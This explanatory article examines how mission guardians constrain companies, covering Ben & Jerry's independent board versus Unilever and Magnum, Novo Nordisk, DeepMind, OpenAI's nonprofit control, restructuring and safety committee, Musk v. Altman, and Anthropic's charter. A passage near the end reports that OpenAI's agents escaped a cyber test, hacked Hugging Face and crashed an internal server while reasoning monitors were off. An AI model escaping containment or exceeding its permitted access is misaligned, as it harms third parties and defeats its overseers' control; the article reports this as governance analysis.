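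A specific prohibition is likely to bind directors more tightly than a goal. Directors have to weigh a goal such as "promote public health" against shareholders' returns, but a clause such as "the company shall not make or sell tobacco products" leaves them nothing to weigh. A shareholder could ask a court to stop a violation under what remains of the *ultra vires* rule. However, a prohibition that seems wise when the founders write it may later prevent something useful or fail to cover a danger they didn't foresee.

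How long any of these clauses lasts depends on how hard it is to amend. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the mission would restore the protection that Delaware removed in 2020. This works only while people who want to keep the mission hold more than a third of the votes, and a growing company usually has to sell more shares, which can reduce their portion of the vote.

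## Can a guardian outside the shareholders protect a mission?

A mission guardian is a person or body, not chosen by ordinary shareholders, with legal power to protect a company's mission. A guardian can last for decades if it holds votes that investors can't take away and the mission costs those investors little, as at the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company, had a harder job because their mission could cost the owner a great deal of money and they had a contract but no shares. They got along with the owner for about twenty years, then lost a public fight over sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and by January 2026 they had all left the board.

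### Four legal designs

In the simplest design, a foundation holds enough voting shares to elect most of the board. A foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it, and it can block a takeover by refusing to sell its shares. For example, the Hershey Trust, a charitable trust that supports a school, has about 80% of the votes at the Hershey chocolate company (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

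A purpose trust holds property for a goal, rather than for particular people as an ordinary private trust does. It has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees for neglecting their duties, so its documents usually name someone to enforce the trust. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the outdoor-clothing company, gave all the company's voting shares to a purpose trust and the other shares to a nonprofit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a purpose trust.

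A special share can carry a veto over a few specified decisions, such as selling the company or rewriting its mission, even if the share has almost no financial value. Governments have used these "golden shares" to block foreign takeovers of privatized companies. A contract can also reserve board seats for directors whom the owner does not choose, as one did at Ben & Jerry's.

| Design and example | What the guardian can block | Who chooses the guardian | Who can remove it |
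|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation with voting control: Novo Nordisk Foundation | Takeovers and other decisions that need its votes | The foundation's existing board | Not the company's other shareholders |
| Purpose trust: Patagonia Purpose Trust | Anything that needs a shareholder vote | Depends on the trust's documents; the founding family still guides it | Depends on the trust's documents |
| Special share: OpenAI Foundation | Changes to the company's public benefit and some large deals | The foundation's existing directors | Not the investors, though state attorneys general can intervene |
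| Contract: Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Uses of the brand that they reasonably consider harmful to its integrity | The independent directors themselves | Under the contract, the owner, but only if most of the independent directors ask |

### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. The company gave 7.5% of its pretax profits to its own charitable foundation, opposed growth hormones in dairy cows and bought from suppliers that employed formerly homeless people. By 1999 its share price had fallen by almost half from its 1993 peak. In April 2000 the board approved an offer from the consumer-goods company Unilever of $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total (Unilever, 2000).

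*The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (Page and Katz, 2012) disputes the "popular legend" that the law forced the company's directors to sell. Since 1998, Vermont's statute had expressly allowed directors of public companies to consider the community and the benefits of staying independent. Refusing to sell would still have been uncomfortable. Several shareholders had sued to get the highest price, according to *Social Mission Impossible* (2023), a law review article on the case.

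To acquire Ben & Jerry's, Unilever accepted very unusual terms. It became the only shareholder, but the merger agreement gave it only two of the eleven board seats. The nine independent directors would choose their own successors, and Unilever promised not to remove any of them unless a majority of the nine asked for it in writing. The former directors later stressed this promise in a court filing, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026).

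The board had "primary responsibility" for preserving the company's historical social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that most directors reasonably found inconsistent with that integrity. It also decided how to divide the company's charitable giving. Unilever kept all other powers. It appointed the chief executive after consulting the board, and so indirectly controlled the staff, the budget and the company's website.

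The arrangement worked well enough for two decades. The company supported same-sex marriage in Australia and the Black Lives Matter movement. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. Tensions were frequent, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but the disputes stayed private.

### The Israeli license

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to the settlement sales. But Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of their location, according to Fried and Reiter, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements while he sold throughout Israel.

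On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that selling ice cream in the occupied territory was "inconsistent with our values" and that it would not renew Zinger's license at the end of 2022. It also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, included that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

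At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever shares. Members of Congress complained, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently transferring the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names, so he no longer needed a license that the board could refuse to renew.

The board sued Unilever in July and settled in December without getting the Israeli rights back. Unilever agreed to make two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and later promised $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. The settlement led to another dispute when Unilever rejected the groups proposed by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. In March 2024, an arbitrator found Unilever's first refusal reasonable.

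In November 2024 the board sued Unilever again, alleging that it had failed to pay money it owed and had blocked statements about the war in Gaza. The board later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump and forced out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

### How the directors lost their seats

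In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as Magnum and kept 19.9% of the new company, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This disqualified three of them, including Mittal, who had joined in 2008. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it. Six of the eight directors had left by late January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the other two had ties to the owners.

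The contract restricted Magnum's power to dismiss directors, so Magnum changed the bylaws on who could serve as a director. Magnum says the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. The former directors disagree and added the changes to their lawsuit.

On August 21, 2026, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The directors can still sue in their own right over the missed payments and can challenge the new eligibility rules, so they may yet win on the term limits.

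Castel acknowledged that the parts of the agreement giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting its power to sue (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The merger agreement says Ben & Jerry's may get a court order to stop a breach. If only the company can ask for that order, the right is of very little use, because Magnum chooses the company's chief executive and would be the defendant.

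Ten days after the ruling, Mirza (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* that the company had three new independent directors, with experience in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. They may defend the mission well, but they know how their predecessors left. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

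Two related disputes continue. Mittal sued for defamation in March, and Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that the company accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in June 2025, saying its trustees resisted an audit. In July 2026 the foundation warned that its operations were at risk, although Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

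### The argument that guardians do too much

Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff often own shares. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, of Harvard Law School, argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can pay its managers for raising profits but has no comparable way to measure and reward benefits to society. If investors also can't remove the guardians, little stops them from pursuing a personal cause or overestimating their own power.

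Fried and Reiter use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the danger that guardians will both hurt investors and achieve the opposite of what they wanted. They say this happened at Ben & Jerry's and again at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors tried to fire the chief executive in 2023 and most of them lost their seats. They know of only one other company, Anthropic, that combines outside investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. At Anthropic, a large majority of shareholders can end the guardians' powers. They think this "kill switch" makes a similar crisis much less likely but admit it also weakens the guardians. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove.

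Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. That is a reason to check the paper's account of events, although much of it relies on public documents.

The harm to Unilever's investors was real, but its size is very uncertain. Fried and Reiter say Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period in July 2021. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results in July, and in January 2022 investors reacted badly to its failed bid for a business owned by the drug maker GSK. New York's state pension fund sold $111 million of shares, less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion. The boycott probably did Unilever considerable harm through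 legal fees, lost goodwill and demands on managers' time, but nobody has separated its effect on the share price from the effects of these other events.

The claim that the directors defeated their own purpose is stronger, since Zinger went from a license that could expire to permanent rights. But he would probably have kept selling ice cream in the settlements if the board had done nothing, so the directors lost their influence over those sales but did not cause them. They may also have cared more about taking a public stand than about the result, a possibility Fried and Reiter mention in a footnote.

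Fried and Reiter also argue that the decision fell outside the mission, which had focused on matters such as sustainable farming and philanthropy and had to be "nonpartisan". The company's articles support the board more than this suggests, because they refer to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", which could easily cover a military occupation.

*Social Mission Impossible* argues almost the opposite, that the directors had too little protection. It proposes that courts recognize a duty on parent companies to support the missions of subsidiaries like Ben & Jerry's. Both accounts fit the facts, since the directors had enough power to start a fight with Unilever but too little to win it.

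### What three companies can show

Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail. If they were a random sample and two of them had failed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 9% to 99%.

Fried and Reiter also include only companies where the mission sharply conflicts with profit, which makes a damaging conflict more likely. The two failures differed in how much power the directors had. OpenAI's nonprofit directors fully controlled its business in 2023, but the directors of Ben & Jerry's had only a few specific powers.

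The paper treats the Ben & Jerry's directors as "fully insulated" from the owner. That was already doubtful when the paper appeared in May 2026, after Magnum had changed the bylaws, and Castel's ruling has made it more doubtful. Fried and Reiter reply that Unilever behaved for more than four years as if it could not remove the directors. This is a fair point, but it suggests that the directors' protection came partly from Unilever's caution, which Magnum did not share.

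The paper does establish, more narrowly, that a guardian can badly damage its own cause and that a design that works with its first directors may fail with their successors. Fried and Reiter also point out that if one company gives up a profitable but harmful project, a competitor without guardians may take it over. A guardian's veto therefore may not prevent the harm.

### Novo Nordisk and the survival figures

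Eric Ries gives a much more successful example in his Thought Economics interview. In the 1920s August Krogh, a Danish Nobel laureate, and his wife Marie, a doctor with diabetes, arranged to bring insulin production from Canada to Denmark. They worried that a company selling a drug people needed to survive might charge whatever it liked, so they put the business under a nonprofit foundation. That business became part of what is now Novo Nordisk. Ries says the foundation's trustees later stopped the company from selling itself, a decision he credits with creating more than $500 billion for shareholders. He is giving the trustees credit for everything the company invented afterwards, but they did preserve its independence.

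Fried and Reiter doubt that this should reassure investors in a company like OpenAI. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first objective is to give the business a stable basis. Its other three objectives are to support medical research, diabetes research in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. All of these need money, so the foundation and outside investors both want the company to earn profits.

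This also weakens Ries's example, though he doesn't discuss it. None of the foundation's four objectives mentions the price of medicine, the Kroghs' original worry in his story. The foundation may fund excellent research, but its voting control alone does not make insulin affordable. A foundation also controls Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, which is a for-profit company.

Ries says companies with this structure have a 60% chance of surviving to their fiftieth year, compared with 10% for conventional companies. He names no study in the interview, but the claim resembles research on Danish foundations by Steen Thomsen and colleagues. Their paper *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer than other companies. That supports Ries's claim that these companies last longer, though not necessarily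 his figures.

If companies disappear at a steady rate *d* each year, the share that survives 50 years is (1 − *d*)⁵⁰. Survival of 60% means losing about 1% of companies a year, and survival of 10% means losing about 4.5%. Part of this gap could come from which companies foundations own.

Founders often give a company to a foundation after it has already succeeded. Poul Due Jensen founded the Danish pump maker Grundfos in 1945 and transferred a majority of it to a foundation in 1975. Suppose 4.5% of companies disappear each year, and founders give some of those that reach age 30 to foundations that have no effect on survival. About 40% of the donated companies would reach age 50, since (1 − 0.045)²⁰ ≈ 0.40, compared with 10% of all companies. The foundations would appear to quadruple the survival rate, but only because every donated company had already survived 30 years.

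A fair study would measure survival from the date the foundation takes control, and compare each company with an ordinary one of the same age, size and financial health. It would also separate bankruptcies from takeovers. Foundations can refuse to sell, so if takeovers count as failures, their companies will survive longer almost by definition. Even a fair study of survival would not show whether a foundation protects a company's mission, since a company can survive long after abandoning it.

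### DeepMind asks after the sale

DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, tried to get an independent legal structure several years after Google bought it in 2014. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that the founders had negotiated with Google for years. They thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build, and one of their ideas was a legal form used by nonprofits. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

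DeepMind had little to bargain with because Google's parent, Alphabet, already owned it and was paying for its research. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million and Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. Ben & Jerry's got its unusual terms because Unilever wanted to close the purchase, but DeepMind's founders were asking Google to give up control it had already bought.

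## What happened when OpenAI's mission and its investors' interests conflicted?

OpenAI had what DeepMind's founders wanted: a nonprofit controlled it before any investor put money in, and investors accepted that its mission ranked above their returns. But when the nonprofit's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, staff and investors forced them to take him back within five days. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the limit on investors' profits and kept the mission's absolute priority only for safety and security decisions. In May 2026 a jury found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue over OpenAI's charitable purpose, so no court has decided whether OpenAI abandoned that purpose.

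### A charity with investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its charter, reproduced in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, gave it the specific purpose of funding research, development and distribution of AI technology that would "benefit the public". The charter ruled out "the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicated the nonprofit's property to its purposes. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and under its early bylaws only the directors could elect or remove a director.

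The nonprofit later restated its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most valuable work better than people can. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes this statement of purpose. OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to pursue it, unlike Starbucks' directors, who may drop their company's mission whenever they like.

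Donations could not pay for the computers and researchers OpenAI needed, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable.

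OpenAI also warned investors that it might never make a profit and that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make one. It advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Not For Private Gain points out that the subsidiary's operating agreement made the mission the primary duty of the people in charge. Microsoft invested in 2019 and put in $10 billion more in 2023.

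### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders. No investor had a vote. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

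The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had made the directors' job harder. Toner gave more detail on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked.

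Altman has described the episode as "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He also apologized for how he had handled a dispute with one director, who he believed was harming the company. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development. It said that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

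OpenAI published only the summary of the review, and the new directors who commissioned it had already agreed to work with Altman. According to Gioino, former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them. Both the summary and the testimony present the dispute as mainly about trust, and neither describes an argument over a particular dangerous model. But directors can't supervise safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, so the summary separates trust from safety too sharply.

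The conflict with investors' interests came after Altman's dismissal. OpenAI was about to let employees sell some of their shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Investors pressed for Altman's return. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who was one of the directors, also signed. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

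### Why legal power was not enough

No court overruled the directors, and they could legally have refused to resign and kept their new interim chief executive. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That was a defensible reading of the charter, which committed the nonprofit to a goal and never required its business to survive.

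However, the directors controlled the company's legal structure but not what made it valuable. The researchers could resign, and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them, which gave it leverage without a vote. If most of them had moved, the directors would have supervised an almost empty laboratory while the researchers built the same technology at a company with no nonprofit overseeing it. It is hard to see how that would have served the mission.

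The employees probably had mixed motives. Many were loyal to Altman or angry at how the board had treated him, but they also had a lot of money at stake in the share sale. Capping investors' returns does little to protect the mission from financial pressure if the staff are also paid in shares.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave the public and employees one vague sentence of explanation and had not secured the support of Microsoft or the senior staff. They might have lasted longer if they had published their reasons and had a respected successor ready, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the structure. Jesse Fried, who thinks the directors defeated their own purpose, told Gioino that "all the board members who cared about safety are gone". However, D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat.

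### The October 2025 restructuring

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to drop its capped-profit structure, and at first it proposed ending the nonprofit's control as well. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, objected. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter the following May that the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder in a new public benefit corporation (PBC). The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025.

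The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft had 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The Foundation also holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed by OpenAI. It can remove directors too, but the memorandum doesn't describe that power as "sole", so other shareholders may also have some power to remove them. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control", but this confuses a share of the company's value with the right to choose its directors.

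The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change the mission in its charter or rewrite its governance guidelines
- sell itself or its main assets
- issue more Class N stock, or amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder
- create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for an existing class

These powers last only while the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, and its board may give the stock up. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of the Class N rights. The memorandum gives the attorney general time to examine such a change but no veto, so the attorney general would probably have to sue to stop it. Disputes over the memorandum go to a state court in San Francisco.

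The Foundation's stake also gives it a financial interest. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) puts the stake at close to $200 billion. If OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion, 20 times the minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend over the next year. Its directors could sincerely believe that a higher share price helps humanity, because it helps the Foundation fund medical research. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a similar reason to want profits.

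### What directors may consider on safety

The attorneys general dealt with this problem only for decisions about safety and security. On these, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California memorandum has the same rule and requires the company to put it in its charter, which makes the rule harder to abandon than a published policy.

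Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help criminals attack hospitals, and that delaying it for three months to add safeguards would cost $5 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh the shareholders' interest in that $5 billion against the danger, and a court would accept almost any informed and disinterested decision. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the shareholders' interest at all. This rule is stricter than an ordinary PBC's balancing duty, but it covers less than OpenAI's old operating agreement did.

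| Company | On safety and security | On everything else |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary before October 2025 | Mission comes first | Mission comes first |
| Ordinary PBC | Directors balance shareholders' returns, the people affected and the public benefit | Same |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Directors consider only the mission | Directors balance shareholders' returns, the people affected and the mission |

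Much depends on which decisions count as safety issues. Stopping the release of a dangerous model clearly counts, but a military contract, advertising aimed at lonely users or a decision to train models faster might not. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of what counts.

OpenAI's directors could also argue that making money serves the mission, because humanity is safer if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones, and staying ahead takes revenue. The rule forbids them to weigh shareholders' wealth, but it doesn't clearly forbid this argument. A court would find it very hard to tell whether a director believed it or was thinking about the share price.

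### The safety committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

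The committee has used these powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than a policy document, although outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent or well staffed enough. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they had their own staff. Apart from Kolter, every Foundation director also sat on the company's board in September 2026. The attorneys general had required a second Foundation-only director by late October, and OpenAI had not yet named one. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation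 a "grantmaking organization", even though the Foundation can stop the company from releasing its products.

The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's main power, which is to dismiss the company's directors, because directors are unlikely to dismiss themselves over a decision they approved. OpenAI's defenders could answer that people who sit on both boards know the business better and can act sooner. The memorandum also requires yearly training to remind them that their duties are to the mission, but they would still be reviewing their own decisions.

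The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, was the first public crisis for the company's structure. On June 27, responders at OpenAI linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. Its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

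Not For Private Gain lists the mission-only rule as "potentially noncompliant" because of such incidents. A violation has not been established, because the rule binds directors, and nobody has shown that the directors knew of these choices or that anyone weighed shareholders' returns in making them. The staff may have misjudged the danger. The incident is stronger evidence that the committee did not hear about problems in time, or could not act on them, but OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee knew. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, and in August the company promised new safeguards and slowed its training.

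### How "safely" left the mission

OpenAI's nonprofit describes its mission each year on a federal tax form, and it changed the wording six times in nine filings, according to Fortune. The removal of "safely" from the latest version drew the most attention, as in The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), but the nonprofit had removed other commitments too.

| Document | Safety | Investors' returns | Openness |
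|---|---|---|---|
| California registration, 2017 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "openly share its plans and capabilities" |
| Tax form for 2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same phrase as in 2017 | Not mentioned |
| Tax form for 2024, filed in 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The newest version of OpenAI's mission is only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It omits the word "safely" and an earlier phrase about financial return. The removal of that phrase matters at least as much to the conflict with investors as the removal of "safely". The phrase had become hard to defend at a company whose shareholders expect unlimited profits.

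The change makes little legal difference. The nonprofit's charter sets its purpose, and a summary on a tax form can't amend the charter. Under the California memorandum, the charter's mission stayed the same after the restructuring, and the company's mission must be identical to it. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. Fried also told Gioino that the deletion was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

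The old wording could even help an attorney general enforce the mission, since a charity's public statements may help define its purpose and years of tax forms could show what OpenAI had promised. The deletion is more useful as evidence of how OpenAI now wants to present itself, though OpenAI may have shortened the statement simply to match its charter.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August. By then he was running a competitor, xAI. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning his gifts into a business, that they and OpenAI had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the for-profit structure and direct as much as $150 billion to charity. His expert attributed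 $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

Donors usually can't sue over how a charity uses their money, so Musk had to show that his gifts came with conditions. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring, calling whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She later let the claim go to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear but noted Musk's claim that he gave on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

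The trial began on April 27, 2026, and the jury heard more than 20 witnesses. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about a journal entry saying it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, tried to merge it into Tesla and stopped funding it when they refused. Much of both sides' evidence concerned who had behaved worse, which would not settle what the charity's purpose required.

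On May 18 the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and filed the federal case on August 5, 2024, so he lost if he had known about the conduct before August 5, 2021. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had. OpenAI had pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said removed the profit caps. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims.

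Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury answered only the first question on its form. It did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached one, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, told reporters that the verdict confirmed OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization". The verdict did not confirm this, because the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk's lawyer, Molo, believes he would have won on the trust claim, but the jury did not decide that either.

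The verdict suggests that a mission is hard to enforce when it erodes gradually. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary, then much larger investors, and finally ordinary shares with no cap on returns. A donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to show, while one who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline. The attorneys general are better placed because they can examine a restructuring before it happens, as they did in 2025.

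Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on what she considered substantial evidence (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims, and Molo said he would ask permission to appeal before the remaining claims are resolved (Local News Matters, *The jury leaves us hanging*). In August 2025, the judge let OpenAI proceed with its own claims, including that Musk harassed it and made "a sham bid" for its assets (BNN Bloomberg, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025).

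### Going public

The verdict removed one obstacle to selling shares to the public. In June 2026 OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, announced that it had confidentially filed for a listing (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The company added that some things were "likely easier as a private company". In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work required on safety and alignment (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In December Brockman called 2027 the most likely year.

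OpenAI needs the money. *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites reports that the company would spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, up from a planned $25 billion, and that its annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. In a memo, Brockman told staff to "lean into the pressures" of running a disciplined business. He also replaced weekly users with a measure of revenue as the company's main metric. None of this breaches the mission-only rule, which doesn't apply to ordinary business decisions, but the people who make those decisions also decide how long to test a model.

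A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because public investors could buy shares without Class N rights. But it would make lawsuits easier. At a valuation of $852 billion, the stake shareholders need to sue over the balancing duty would fall from about $17 billion of stock to $2 million. Investors, even a small group, could then sue if they thought the board was neglecting their returns or the mission, though they would still have to overcome the law's strong protection for directors.

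Investors might also refuse to pay full price for shares that give them so little power over the board. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made a listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Ending OpenAI's memorandum with California requires written consent from both sides.

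## What is Anthropic legally bound to do?

Anthropic's directors must balance the responsible development of AI against shareholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, informed and disinterested directors can strike almost any balance between the two. A trust with no financial stake in the company chooses four of the seven directors. However, the founders control most other shareholder votes, and they and the employees can together overrule the trust. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments to pause in its safety framework. This did not require a shareholder vote because the framework is not in the company's charter.

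### The public benefit in the charter

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its 2021 charter defined its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 replaced that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity", according to Willison (2026), who compared copies that the AI-safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, still describes the benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

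The newer wording drops the three kinds of improvement and has a longer time horizon. A board could more easily use it to defend giving up sales now to prevent a disaster in ten years. But under both versions, building advanced AI is part of the benefit. A director can stress the word "responsible" to argue for delaying a model, while a colleague can stress "development" to argue for releasing it. A court would struggle to call either of them unfaithful to the charter.

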